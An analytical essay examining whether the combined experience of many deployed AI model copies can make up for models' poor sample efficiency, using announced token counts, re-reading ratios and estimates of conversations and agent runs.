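# How much experience deployed AI models gather, compared with human lifetimes of learning

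## The argument that many copies can make up for slow learning

The developer of a popular large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, runs many identical copies of it at once. Together, these copies process far more text in a day than a person encounters in a working life. But a model typically needs many more examples than a person does to learn a skill. Some writers infer that the number of copies can make up for this slow learning. If the developer trained the model on the combined experience of all the copies, every copy would benefit from what any one of them encountered. Whether these writers are right depends on how much experience the copies gather, how much of it the developer can use, and how well a model learns from it.

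### How a model learns, and when it stops

Models process text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. A model predicts the next token from the text so far, using billions or trillions of numbers called weights. The weights start out random. The developer runs the model over a pretraining corpus, a huge collection of web pages, books and code. At each token, the training program compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. The developer then tunes the model on expert examples and human preferences. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, describe this combination of pretraining and tuning as the approach of "the era of human data". More recently, developers have added a large amount of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many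 times and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts.

After that the developer freezes the weights and loads them onto many machines. A developer's fleet is all the running copies of its models. Users can talk to a frozen model for months without changing it, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out.

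A frozen model can still adapt within a conversation, because each prediction draws on everything in the conversation so far. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, described this effect in a June 2025 essay on the site of his Dwarkesh Podcast. When he drafts an essay with a model, its suggestions are poor for the first four paragraphs and become useful once he has shown it his own rewrites, but the improvement is lost when the session ends. The developer can't simply keep every session open, because this temporary memory, though rich, is far too bulky to accumulate over a career. Patel's later essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026) gives figures for Llama 3 70B, an openly available model. Its temporary memory grows by 320 kilobytes with each token it processes, while its weights hold only about 0.075 bits for each token of its training text.

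To make a lesson permanent, the developer has to collect records of use, train on them, and replace the weights in every deployed copy. Researchers use the term continual learning for a system in which experience routinely changes the model. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reported that no frontier model could yet learn in its weights this way, and in August 2026 Patel was still describing it as a future ability.

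An accountant who discovers that a program drops the leading zeros from invoice numbers will remember it next year, but her colleagues will not know it unless she tells them. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural network research, bases much of his case for the superiority of digital minds on their ability to share learning more directly. Hinton (2023) explains in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that thousands of identical digital agents can study thousands of different datasets. Each copy works out how it would change its weights to absorb what it saw, and then all of them adopt the average change. In an interview excerpted by CEOInterviews, Hinton said that copies with a trillion connections would exchange on the order of a trillion bits this way. MIT Sloan quotes him on how long and painful it would be for a person to teach others quantum mechanics,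 whereas when one model learns something "all the others know it".

Developers already train large models by splitting the data among many machines and averaging the resulting weight changes, but copies at work for users compute no weight changes. If they did, a change from only one copy in a thousand would shrink to a thousandth of its size in the average. Lessons that many copies encountered independently would still have a strong effect, but one that a single copy encountered once might have little effect unless the developer singled it out for extra training.

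### The premises

To amortize a cost is to spread it over many uses. The amortization argument holds that pooled learning pays off because the developer bears its cost once and the result serves every copy. It has five premises:

1. Copies at work gather a large volume of experience.
2. The developer can collect that experience.
3. The experience contains lessons that the model has not already learned.
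4. Training can extract those lessons and store them in the weights.
5. The new weights serve every copy.

The conclusion depends on all five, and a surplus in one does not make up for a failure in another. For example, the model will learn nothing from a trillion tokens of conversation if the developer has promised to delete them.

Patel argues that deployment records contain lessons because only deployment reveals what happens inside the organizations that use a model, what they want from it, and which mistakes it tends to make there. He compares today's models to a brilliant graduate student who has never been allowed to take an internship. This is plausible as an account of what the records could contain, but it leaves open how often the record of a mistake shows that it was one.

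Extracting lessons from experience is harder than gathering it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025) reprints a comment on Patel's June 2025 essay in which Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, named two weaknesses. Models are worse than people at judging whether they have done something well, particularly when training rewards them for passing their own judgement. They also learn less from a given amount of experience (lower sample efficiency). Greenblatt thinks both are differences of degree and are shrinking.

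Every copy of a model can run the same updated weights, but what one copy learns may not be useful to the others. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel recalls a dinner with a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher at the dinner called this a textbook problem for deep learning. Patel argues that the skill depends on how each laboratory prepares its slides, and that jobs consist largely of such local skills. A developer could give each customer a separate set of weights, but this would lose much of the efficiency of sharing one set. By Patel's rough calculation in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), a large model runs efficiently only when one set of weights generates more than 2,400 texts at once, and serving a lone user with private weights might be a hundred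 times less efficient in its use of computing power.

### Two versions: volume and cost

Writers who appeal to the advantage of many copies often run together two claims that need different evidence.

In the volume version of the argument, the quantity of data makes up for poor sample efficiency. An anonymous commenter on Patel's December 2025 essay argues that a collective of AI agents might need 1,000 times more data than a person to get good at something, but with tens of thousands of copies collecting data, it would still learn new jobs faster than people do. On those figures, the collective would learn between 10 and 100 times as fast as a person.

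Whether many copies can make up for slow learning depends on the figures used. Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. He calls this close to a million-fold difference, though the low end of his own range is nearer 50,000. If models need that much more data than people, tens of thousands of copies could well be too few. However, Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page estimated in October 2026 that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, which would be enough to make up the difference. The lifetime ratio may also be the wrong measure, since it compares learning everything from scratch, while a deployed model only has to add to what it knows. Patel thinks this helps less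 than one might expect, because even a fully pretrained model needs material from hundreds of human experts for each new skill and generates hundreds or thousands of attempts at each practice task.

Some kinds of experience do not increase with the number of copies. The same unsigned comment concedes that a collective could not learn to win wars this way, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars. Patel also expects diminishing returns where the work is common. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot on the job and the next thousand less, and he doubts the millionth would see much of importance that the others had missed.

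The cost version of the argument says that slow and expensive learning is affordable when the cost of training is spread over a vast number of users. If training a skill into a model costs $10 million, that is one cent per session over a billion sessions, but $1,000 per session over the 10,000 sessions of a single firm. For common tasks, Patel accepts that developers can be "ludicrously inefficient" in training models and still come out well ahead, because what the models learn is used in billions of sessions.

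Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Train once, deploy many*, give the cost version a mathematical form. Developers commonly train a frontier model on tens of thousands of graphics processors, they note, while each running copy needs only a few dozen. Let *T* be the computation spent on training and *I* the computation spent on running copies. Their model makes two assumptions:

- With training fixed, twice as much running computation yields twice the output, since it pays for twice as many copies.
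- A developer can divide training computation by any factor *x* and keep output the same by multiplying running computation by *x* to the power *c*.

Together these make output proportional to *I* × *T*^*c*. Erdil and Besiroglu put *c* at around 1, with substantial uncertainty. A developer that doubles its chips can double both quantities and get about four times the output. According to the Epoch AI essay, the tradeoff between training and running usually holds over only a few orders of magnitude.

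This calculation does not involve experience from deployment. *T* measures computation, which the developer could use to train on textbooks, on exercises it paid experts to write, or on simulated tasks. The cost version can therefore be right even if the fleet's records are worthless. It also assumes that suitable training material exists, which the volume version has to establish. Spreading the cost of training over a billion users does not make up for a shortage of data. Patel's examples of such shortages are building a company, winning court cases and getting a candidate elected, where one attempt can take months or years and nobody can rerun it a thousand times to find out which decision mattered.

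### Who holds what

Patel is the writer most closely associated with pooled learning, but in 2025 he expected its gains to come only after models could learn well on the job. In a June essay, he called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem". He compared teaching a model by rewriting its instructions to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next beginner written notes. Once models do learn on the job, he argued, copies working throughout the economy could merge what they learn. One AI would then in effect be learning every job in the world, and it might become a superintelligence quite rapidly without further advances in algorithms. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn white-collar work on the job as well as a person does. In December he expected human-level continual learning to take another five to ten years and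 to arrive in stages that rival companies would soon copy. He also passed on a suggestion from the AI researcher Beren Millidge, in which specialized agents go out to work and bring their lessons back to a central model that trains on them in batches.

Patel has since changed his forecast, which no longer depends on pooled experience. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects superintelligence by 2030 because AI systems will take over AI research itself. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still holds that missing learning abilities limit what models can do at work, and remarks that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot be his video editor.

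Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought in 2025 that Patel had overstated the obstacle. He suggested that a user could give a model a curated set of past corrections, leave comments in computer code explaining why an odd-looking choice should stay, and retrain the system from time to time. He also pointed out that human workers are expensive to train, since an American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and a residency. A company willing to invest that much in a specialized model could then copy it, which applies the cost version of the argument to a single occupation. Mowshowitz leaned towards betting on earlier dates than Patel's. However, he only sketched his remedies, and he admitted that he did not know whether one of them worked yet.

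Greenblatt's comment raises a more damaging objection, that for most useful tasks something other than on-the-job learning holds models back. In software engineering, models at the time could not match people who had three hours to work, usually because the models were poor agents or simply confused. If he is right, even perfect pooling would relieve only a minor constraint. Later events partly support both sides. Models have reached or passed human level on some well-scoped work, including coding, without continual learning, much as Greenblatt's view would suggest. But Patel's video editor, who improves by absorbing one employer's taste, remains hard to replace. Greenblatt does not reject the amortization argument in general, since he expects "learn once deploy many" strategies to be among the tricks by which AI overcomes its poor sample efficiency.

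People in the industry disagree widely about how hard continual learning is. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel that the gap is serious, while Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said there was some evidence that the problem is easier than it seems. Amodei's colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution during 2026. In another comment on Patel's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, described a gradual route in which developers add a round of training every week, and eventually every day, using more and more data from real jobs.

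Silver and Sutton, both leading figures in reinforcement learning, predict that experience will become the main source of improvement and dwarf the human data used in today's systems. Their chief example is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. But AlphaProof did not learn from copies serving users, and the checker gave a reliable verdict on every attempt. Mowshowitz objected that this is ordinary synthetic data in a field where checking an answer is easier than finding one, which seems fair. For the future, Silver and Sutton propose an agent that has a continuous stream of experience over months or years, with rewards based on measured consequences such as exam results or a resting heart rate. They offer little support for the idea that many short, unrated chats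 would work as well.

Sutton's more recent work raises a difficulty for the cost version too. He and Khurram Javed, his co-founder at the company Oak Lab, defend a "big world hypothesis". Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarizes it as the view that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's approximations need constant updating. If so, lessons go out of date, and the developer has to keep paying for training it hoped to pay for once.

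### What an estimate has to settle

Testing the amortization argument requires numbers for its premises, starting with the volume of experience. This means estimating how many tokens a fleet processes, and how many of them are new rather than old text that a model reads again at each step. It also means estimating how many episodes those tokens make up, where an episode is one attempt at one task, from the request to the last action. These totals then need to be compared with a working life of 40 years and a pretraining corpus, measured in the same units.

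The estimator then subtracts records the developer may not keep, records that repeat what the model has already seen, and trajectories (full records of episodes) that lack a feedback signal, meaning anything that shows whether the model did well. What is left is the effective experience. Counting it does not show that training can turn it into skill, so the estimator also has to check what happened when developers trained systems on very large amounts of experience, and only then ask whether the pooled gain is big enough to make up for slow learning.

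## Counting the tokens that deployed models process

Most of the public evidence on how much experience a fleet gathers comes from token counts that developers announce at product launches and on earnings calls. These figures count processed tokens, which include everything a model reads or writes while in use, so a token that the model reads ten times adds ten to the total. The amortization argument depends on the smaller number of new tokens, counting each token once, when it first enters a conversation or an agent run (a task that a model works through in many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a code editor). To estimate the number of new tokens, one has to convert the announced figures to a common unit, find out what each one covers, and then divide by the number of times models read the same text.

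### The announced figures

Developers report token counts per minute or per month. A day has 1,440 minutes, so a billion tokens a minute is 1.44 trillion a day. Dividing a monthly count by 30 gives an accurate enough daily figure.

Google publishes two series of token counts. The wider one covers all its "surfaces", meaning every product and service in which its models run. At the company's 2026 developer conference, its chief executive put this total at 9.7 trillion tokens a month in May 2024, roughly 480 trillion in May 2025, and over 3.2 quadrillion (3,200 trillion) in May 2026 (Pichai, 2026, *I/O 2026*). On an earlier earnings call, Pichai (2025) reported 980 trillion for July 2025 and over 1.3 quadrillion for that October.

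The narrower series counts only the tokens that customers' own software sends to and receives from Google's models through an application programming interface, or API. It stood at 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025. Pichai's *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026) reports 10 billion for the next quarter and 16 billion for the one after, and his *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) reports about 22 billion for the second quarter of 2026. Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) gives nearly 32 billion for the third quarter of 2026.

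OpenAI's figures also cover its API. At the company's 2025 developer conference, the programmer Simon Willison recorded rates of 200 million tokens a minute in 2023 and 6 billion in October 2025 in his *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (Willison, 2025). OpenAI (2025) confirms the second figure. OpenAI (2026) reported a rate above 15 billion when it announced a funding round on March 31, 2026. These figures leave out conversations in ChatGPT itself, so they understate the total for OpenAI's models, probably by a lot, given the 1.2 billion weekly users reported in OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

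China's national total was 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026 and had passed 500 trillion by June.

| Date | Scope | Announced figure | Trillion tokens per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Google, all surfaces | 9.7 trillion a month | 0.3 |
| May 2025 | Google, all surfaces | 480 trillion a month | 16 |
| July 2025 | Google, all surfaces | 980 trillion a month | 33 |
| October 2025 | Google, all surfaces | over 1.3 quadrillion a month | 43 |
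| May 2026 | Google, all surfaces | over 3.2 quadrillion a month | 107 |
| Q3 2025 | Google, customers' API use | 7 billion a minute | 10 |
| Q4 2025 | Google, customers' API use | 10 billion a minute | 14 |
| Q1 2026 | Google, customers' API use | 16 billion a minute | 23 |
| Q2 2026 | Google, customers' API use | 22 billion a minute | 32 |
| Q3 2026 | Google, customers' API use | nearly 32 billion a minute | 46 |
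| October 2025 | OpenAI, API | 6 billion a minute | 9 |
| March 2026 | OpenAI, API | over 15 billion a minute | 22 |
| March 2026 | China, all developers | 140 trillion a day | 140 |
| June 2026 | China, all developers | over 500 trillion a day | over 500 |

The companies round these figures quite heavily, so digits beyond the first two are not very reliable. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported that API use grew 40% between the second and third quarters of 2026, but the rounded rates of 22 and 32 billion imply 45%.

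Because the growth is so fast, the common shortcut of multiplying the latest monthly rate by twelve overstates how many tokens were processed in the past year. Google's May 2026 rate gives 38 quadrillion tokens a year, but the rate was much lower for most of the preceding year. If the monthly total grew steadily between announcements, Google's models processed about 20 quadrillion tokens in the twelve months to May 2026, or an average of 54 trillion a day. The higher figure is a reasonable guess at what they would process in the following year if growth stopped, but it is nearly twice the experience Google could have recorded in the year to May 2026.

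Anthropic's token volume can be estimated more roughly from its revenue. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, an investor research page, puts that revenue at a rate of $47 billion a year, or about $129 million a day. It lists the price of Sonnet 5, one of Anthropic's models, as $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. If customers spent all that money on Sonnet 5, they could buy 64 trillion tokens a day of reading or 13 trillion of writing. The true number could be outside this range. Customers also pay for more expensive models, which would lower it, while discounts for re-reading the same text would raise it, and subscribers pay a flat fee however much they use. Still, if Anthropic's models process tens of trillions of tokens a day, their volume would be comparable to that of Google's API business.

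### Why the figures do not add up to a total

Adding up the latest figure in each series to estimate the world's AI experience would count some tokens two or three times. Google's all-surfaces count appears to include its API traffic, since Pichai cites the API rate when explaining the larger number. At the time of the May 2026 conference, that rate was about 19 billion tokens a minute, or 27 trillion a day, roughly a quarter of the 107 trillion total.

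Resellers create a second overlap. OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use many companies' models through one account, publishes token counts for each model. A request sent to Gemini through OpenRouter can appear in OpenRouter's count, Google's API count and Google's all-surfaces count. OpenRouter's numbers help show which models its customers prefer, but they add little or nothing to the total volume. Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, and it is unclear from OpenAI's announcement whether the 15 billion tokens a minute include that usage.

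China's total of over 500 trillion tokens a day is nearly five times Google's count from a month earlier, but it does not measure pooled experience, because it combines the usage of many competing developers' models and those developers do not share their records with one another. If ten developers split the total equally, each would have about 50 trillion tokens a day, less than half of Google's volume. The total also more than tripled in three months, so the officials or companies compiling it may have changed what they counted.

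So the estimate has to be made one developer at a time. Google's all-surfaces figure is the best starting point because it is the only one of these counts meant to cover all of a single developer's deployed models.

### What the counts contain

A processed token may be a word that a user typed, part of a web page that the model looked up, or part of a calculation that nobody reads. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month*, which covers the October 2025 figure, argues that the count mainly measures computing effort and is a poor measure of how much people use the models or what they get out of them.

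Its main evidence is hidden reasoning, the long chain of intermediate steps that many current models write before they answer. The user usually sees only a summary of these steps, or nothing. The Decoder cites an analysis in which one such model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, used about 17 times as many tokens per request as the version before it. If people had kept asking the same questions, the switch alone would have multiplied the token count by about 17.

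This is a good reason not to treat growth in tokens as growth in use, but it does not explain all of the growth. Google's monthly total rose about 134-fold between May 2024 and October 2025. Even if every request had become 17 times as long, which is unlikely, more requests, longer documents and new products would have to explain the remaining factor of nearly eight. The Decoder also noted that growth had slowed by October 2025, when Google's monthly total was rising by about 100 trillion tokens each month, but over the next seven months the average increase was about 270 trillion.

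Hidden reasoning has some value for learning. A developer investigating why an agent deleted the wrong file will find the steps leading up to the deletion more useful than the deletion itself. Those steps can show how the model used what it knew, but because the model wrote them, any fact in them about a customer's business had to come from something it had read. An estimator should therefore keep separate subtotals, where possible, for tokens that came from people and tools and tokens that the model produced. Both are new tokens by the definition used here.

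Search summaries are a large category for Google. AI Overviews, the short answers that Google places above its search results, had over 2.5 billion monthly users in May 2026. Many of these people wanted a list of links and got a model's answer as well. Suppose the model reads 3,000 tokens of web pages to answer a ten-token query, and writes 200 tokens. This adds 3,210 tokens to the count, ten of them from the user. The model doesn't re-read anything, so all 3,210 are new to that exchange, although the web pages may well be in the pretraining corpus already.

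Models convert pictures, sound and video into tokens much as they do with text. Google probably includes these tokens in its total without listing them separately, according to The Decoder. This matters for any comparison with reading, because a short video clip can take up thousands of tokens without containing a word.

The coding tools that Google's own staff use processed half a trillion tokens a day in March 2026 and more than three trillion by May, about 3% of the all-surfaces figure if Google includes them in it. These records are presumably the easiest in the fleet for Google to use. Pichai credits them with creating "a powerful feedback loop" that helped to improve Gemini 3.5, but he doesn't explain whether Google trained the model on the records or had engineers fix the faults they ran into. Only training on the records would be the pooled learning that the amortization argument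 describes.

Token use is also very uneven. In Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive says that the heaviest user at the company uses about 100 billion tokens a month, and that someone elsewhere uses even more. That averages over 38,000 tokens a second. No person could type or read anywhere near that fast, so nearly all of it must be software feeding text to models and models feeding text to themselves. Among Google's cloud customers, 330 each processed more than a trillion tokens in the year to spring 2026, and 35 of those processed more than ten trillion. Those 35 together processed at least 350 trillion tokens, about three times what all of Google's products would have processed in a year at their May 2024 rate. A fleet's experience may therefore depend heavily on what a few dozen firms automate.

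Finally, the amount of text in a token varies. Each developer has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and can replace it with one that cuts more finely. According to AllMind, the tokenizer for Claude 4.7 and later models produces about 30% more tokens for the same text. If an older tokenizer averaged 0.75 words per token, the new one would average a little under 0.6. This difference is small next to the other uncertainties here, but it could easily be mistaken for three months of growth in usage.

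### Text that models read again

Re-reading can inflate a token count far more than a change of tokenizer can. A frozen model keeps nothing from one step to the next except the text it is given. Before each action, the software running an agent therefore sends the model the entire history of the task: the instructions, the earlier actions, and the contents of everything the agent has looked at. Each time, the software resends the same text with a little more added at the end.

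Consider an agent that takes 50 steps, each of which adds 2,000 tokens to the history. Of these, perhaps 1,500 come back from a tool and the model writes the other 500. In the first step the model processes 2,000 tokens, in the second 4,000, and in the fiftieth 100,000. The total is

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2,000 × 1,275 = 2,550,000 processed tokens.

Only 50 × 2,000 = 100,000 of them are new. The ratio of processed to new tokens is 25.5.

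More generally, if each of *n* steps adds *d* tokens, the model processes *d* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens, of which *nd* are new. The ratio of processed tokens to new tokens is (*n* + 1)/2. It doesn't depend on *d*, so an agent that adds 200 tokens per step has the same ratio as one that adds 20,000, if both take the same number of steps.

| Kind of use | Steps or exchanges | Processed tokens per new token |
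|---|---|---|
| Single question and answer | 1 | 1 |
| Short conversation | 3 | 2 |
| Longer conversation | 10 | 5.5 |
| Agent run | 50 | 25.5 |
| Long agent run | 200 | 100.5 |

No re-reading happens when a person asks one question and leaves, or when a company sends a model a million customer reviews, one at a time, and asks whether each is positive.

Real agents depart from the formula in several ways. Most start with a block of fixed instructions, which the model re-reads at every step. If the 50-step agent starts with a 100,000-token manual, it processes 7.55 million tokens, of which 200,000 are new, and the ratio rises to about 38. With a longer manual, the ratio would approach 50, the number of steps.

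Limits on the history lower the ratio of processed tokens to new ones. If the software drops the oldest material whenever the history exceeds 50,000 tokens, the agent processes 1.9 million tokens instead of 2.55 million, and the ratio falls to 19. The difference grows with the length of the run. At 500 steps, the ratio would be about 24 with the limit and 250 without it. Some software also discards the model's hidden reasoning after each step. If the agent in the original example wrote an extra 1,000 tokens of reasoning at every step and the software discarded them, the agent would process 2.6 million tokens, 150,000 of them new, for a ratio of about 17.

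### Measuring the ratio

A developer could calculate the ratio for its fleet from its logs, but outsiders have to infer it. Two statistics could help them.

One is the ratio of input to output tokens. In the 50-step example, the model reads 2,525,000 tokens and writes 25,000, a ratio of 101. A ratio this high suggests a good deal of re-reading but doesn't prove it. A lawyer who pastes in a 100,000-token contract and gets back a 500-token answer produces a ratio of 200 with no re-reading. The ratio also depends on how much of the new text the model writes. If the agent's model wrote 1,500 of every 2,000 new tokens instead of 500, the ratio would fall from 101 to 33, with the same amount of re-reading.

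The cache-hit rate is more informative. Developers save the results of the model's calculations on text it has just read and reuse them when the next request begins with the same text. Each token whose results are reused is a cache hit. In the example, 2,450,000 of the 2,550,000 processed tokens are text that the model has already seen in the same run. If exactly these tokens were cache hits, they would make up 96% of the total, and the remaining 4% would be the new tokens. With a cached share of *h*, the ratio of processed to new tokens is 1/(1 − *h*), so a share of 80% gives a ratio of 5, 90% gives 10, and 95% gives 20. Small errors matter a great deal when the share is high, because moving from 90% to 95% halves the estimate of new tokens.

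Two things can distort the cache-hit rate. Saved results expire, often before a user returns to a conversation, so the old text is counted as new. In the other direction, thousands of users may share the same opening instructions, which can produce cache hits even in a conversation's first request.

Pichai's remarks and OpenAI's announcement give single totals, without separating input from output or cached from uncached tokens. It is also unclear whether the totals include cached tokens. If Google left them out, its total would already be close to a count of new tokens, and dividing it by 25 would give a figure far too low. The totals probably do include cached tokens, because customers pay for them, though at a discount, and a company advertising its scale has little reason to leave them out.

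### An estimate for one fleet

Without a measured ratio of processed to new tokens, an estimator has to assume a mixture of uses. The overall ratio is the total processed tokens divided by the total new tokens, which can be far lower than the average of the separate ratios. Suppose that half of a fleet's processed tokens come from 50-step agents, with a ratio of 25.5, and half from single questions, with a ratio of 1. Out of every 100 processed tokens, the agents contribute 50/25.5, or about 2 new ones, and the single questions contribute 50. The overall ratio is therefore 100/52, or about 1.9, whereas averaging the two ratios would give about 13. If single questions made up only a tenth of the processed tokens, they would still supply about three quarters of the new ones, and the overall ratio would be 7.4.

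According to Google's figures for May 2026, API customers and Google's own engineers accounted for about 30 trillion of the 107 trillion tokens its models processed each day. If all of them were running 50-step agents, about 1.2 trillion of their tokens were new. If the other 76 trillion or so, from search, the Gemini app and other sources, came from conversations of three exchanges, about 38 trillion of those were new. That gives a rough total of 39 trillion new tokens a day. If everything Google's models did resembled a 50-step agent run, the total would be about 4 trillion.

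The higher figure fits better with what is known about Google's products, few of which worked as agents for most users at the time. However, it includes images, video, hidden reasoning and a lot of text from web pages. A reasonable middle estimate for a fleet of this size is ten trillion new tokens a day, which implies a ratio of about ten. This estimate could easily be too high or too low by a factor of four. With the same range of ratios, from 2 to 25.5, OpenAI's API would account for between 0.8 and 11 trillion new tokens a day in March 2026, not counting ChatGPT.

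The ratio of processed to new tokens will probably rise as agents take on longer tasks. Doubling the length of a run from 50 steps to 100 doubles the new tokens but nearly quadruples the processed ones. Google's total of processed tokens grew almost sevenfold between May 2025 and May 2026. If all of that growth had come from longer agent runs, with no change in their number, the amount of new text would have grown only about 2.6-fold.

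## Counting conversations, agent runs and completed tasks

For learning a job, the episode (one attempt at one task) is a better unit than the token. People learn much of a job by trying to do something and finding out whether it worked. A count of new tokens measures how much text enters a fleet's records, but not how often a model made an attempt whose result it could have learned. A programmer who spends a day on a fault and then finds that her fix broke the payroll system learns one important thing from that day, however many pages of code she read. Similarly, an agent run that adds 100,000 new tokens may end in a single failed test. Developers don't publish counts of episodes, so outsiders have to estimate them from the numbers of users and messages.

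### Messages and conversations

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest public studies of chatbot use. OpenAI says it draws on 1.5 million conversations and covers consumer use, so it leaves out business accounts. According to figures cited by Epoch AI, ChatGPT users sent 2.627 billion messages a day in June 2025, up from 451 million a year earlier. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time, so each sent an average of about 3.75 messages a day. At the same rate, the 1.2 billion weekly users of September 2026 would send about 4.5 billion messages a day.

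That rate may have changed. Epoch AI projected 4 billion messages a day for September 2025 by extending the earlier growth. Another year of growth at that pace would give 23 billion, an average of 19 a day per weekly user, including people who open ChatGPT only once a week. This is hard to believe, so 4.5 billion is the safer figure, although it could well be too low.

One task can take several messages. Someone who asks for a cover letter, then a shorter one, then a warmer closing line has sent three messages about one letter. If users send an average of three messages per conversation, ChatGPT handles about 1.5 billion conversations a day. With an average of two, it would handle 2.25 billion, and with five, 0.9 billion.

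### Agent runs

OpenAI's main agent, Codex, began as a coding tool and now also drafts documents and analyzes data. Its reported number of weekly users rose from 1.6 million in March (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million*) to over 5 million in early June (OpenAI, 2026, *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone*) and 20 million in August, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (2026, *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？*). At the end of September, Codex and ChatGPT Work, a sister product for office tasks, had a reported combined total of over 35 million (三易生活, 2026, *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿*).

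Part of this growth may come from a change in what OpenAI counts. By July the company was announcing one combined user number for both products. *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (字母榜, 2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not explained what made a user "active" or over what period.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives the best description of a single run. It covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session the user sends about four prompts. Each prompt leads to around ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command, and about 2,400 words of output. A session therefore comes to roughly 40 actions and 9,600 words, or 13,000 output tokens. A novice's prompt typically leads to five actions and 600 words, and an expert's to 12 actions and 3,200 words.

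The number of runs each user starts is less clear. Anthropic's sessions came from about 235,000 people, but they are a sample, so the average of fewer than two sessions per person in seven months doesn't show how often people start one. Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. If each session took an hour of the user's time, that would be 20 sessions a week. Many of OpenAI's 35 million users started recently and probably do less. If they each started ten runs a week, the total would be 350 million a week, or 50 million a day. At three runs a week each, it would be 15 million a day, and at thirty, 150 million.

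This estimate counts a whole session as one episode, even when the user steps in several times. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex use conducted for OpenAI, offers some support for this. According to Buteau's summary of the paper, a user's first prompt is twice as likely as the fourth to request a task of more than an hour. This suggests people hand over the whole job at the start and use later prompts to correct or extend it. Always-on agents will make episodes harder to separate. OpenAI's Dots, launched in September 2026, can watch a user's messages overnight and flag the urgent ones in the morning, and it is unclear where one attempt ends and the next begins.

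Conversations and agent runs are also hard to tell apart. Johnston and colleagues found that in one week of June 2026, 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns used at least one external tool. (A turn is one prompt and everything the model does in response.) Applying these shares to the estimates above gives about 120 million tool-using turns a day in OpenAI's agents and nearly a billion in ChatGPT. Counting every tool-using turn as an agent run would therefore place most agent runs in ChatGPT, where many of them may involve only a web search.

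Agents already produce a large share of the output tokens from OpenAI's models, but conversations still outnumber agent runs by about 30 to one. Fewer than 1% of active individual users had used Codex in the previous 28 days, yet Codex produced 16.5% of the output tokens that individual users generated across the two products. In organizations, 17.3% of users produced 63.3% of the output tokens through Codex.

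None of these figures includes work that customers' software sends to a model without a person present. A company that has a model sort a million customer reviews creates a million very small episodes in an afternoon. Anthropic left this kind of use out of its study but describes it as a substantial share of activity.

### Which jobs the fleet encounters

By mid-2025 more than 70% of ChatGPT messages were unrelated to work, up from 53% a year earlier, according to *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, the United Nations University's summary of a study by Chatterji and colleagues. The study found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations, while programming was a small share. Forklightning, a newsletter by one of the study's co-authors, gives 28.3% for practical guidance, including 10.2% for tutoring and teaching,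 and 21.3% for seeking information.

Only about 39% of work messages to ChatGPT are specific to any occupation. This estimate is calculated from two figures in Chin and Richmond (2026). *Work at the Frontier* reports that 16.8% of work messages concern tasks associated with an occupation other than the user's own, and that these make up 43.5% of all occupation-specific messages. If less than 30% of all messages are about work, then under 12% are occupation-specific. That is still about half a billion messages a day, although the 30% and 39% figures come from different samples a year apart.

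The 16.8% also shows that a message about an occupation's tasks doesn't always come from someone who does that job. When workers asked ChatGPT for help with another occupation's tasks, those tasks were most often in marketing or engineering. A baker who asks for an advertising slogan gives the model a marketing task, but little experience of what a marketing department does with a slogan.

Agent sessions contain more of the work itself, but cover a narrower set of jobs. In Anthropic's sample, 56% of sessions went to writing, fixing or testing code, 17% to operating software, 14% to planning and exploring, and 13% to analysis or prose. Where Anthropic could infer the user's occupation, computing was the largest group, followed by business and finance. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent on writing and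 data analysis roughly doubled to 20%.

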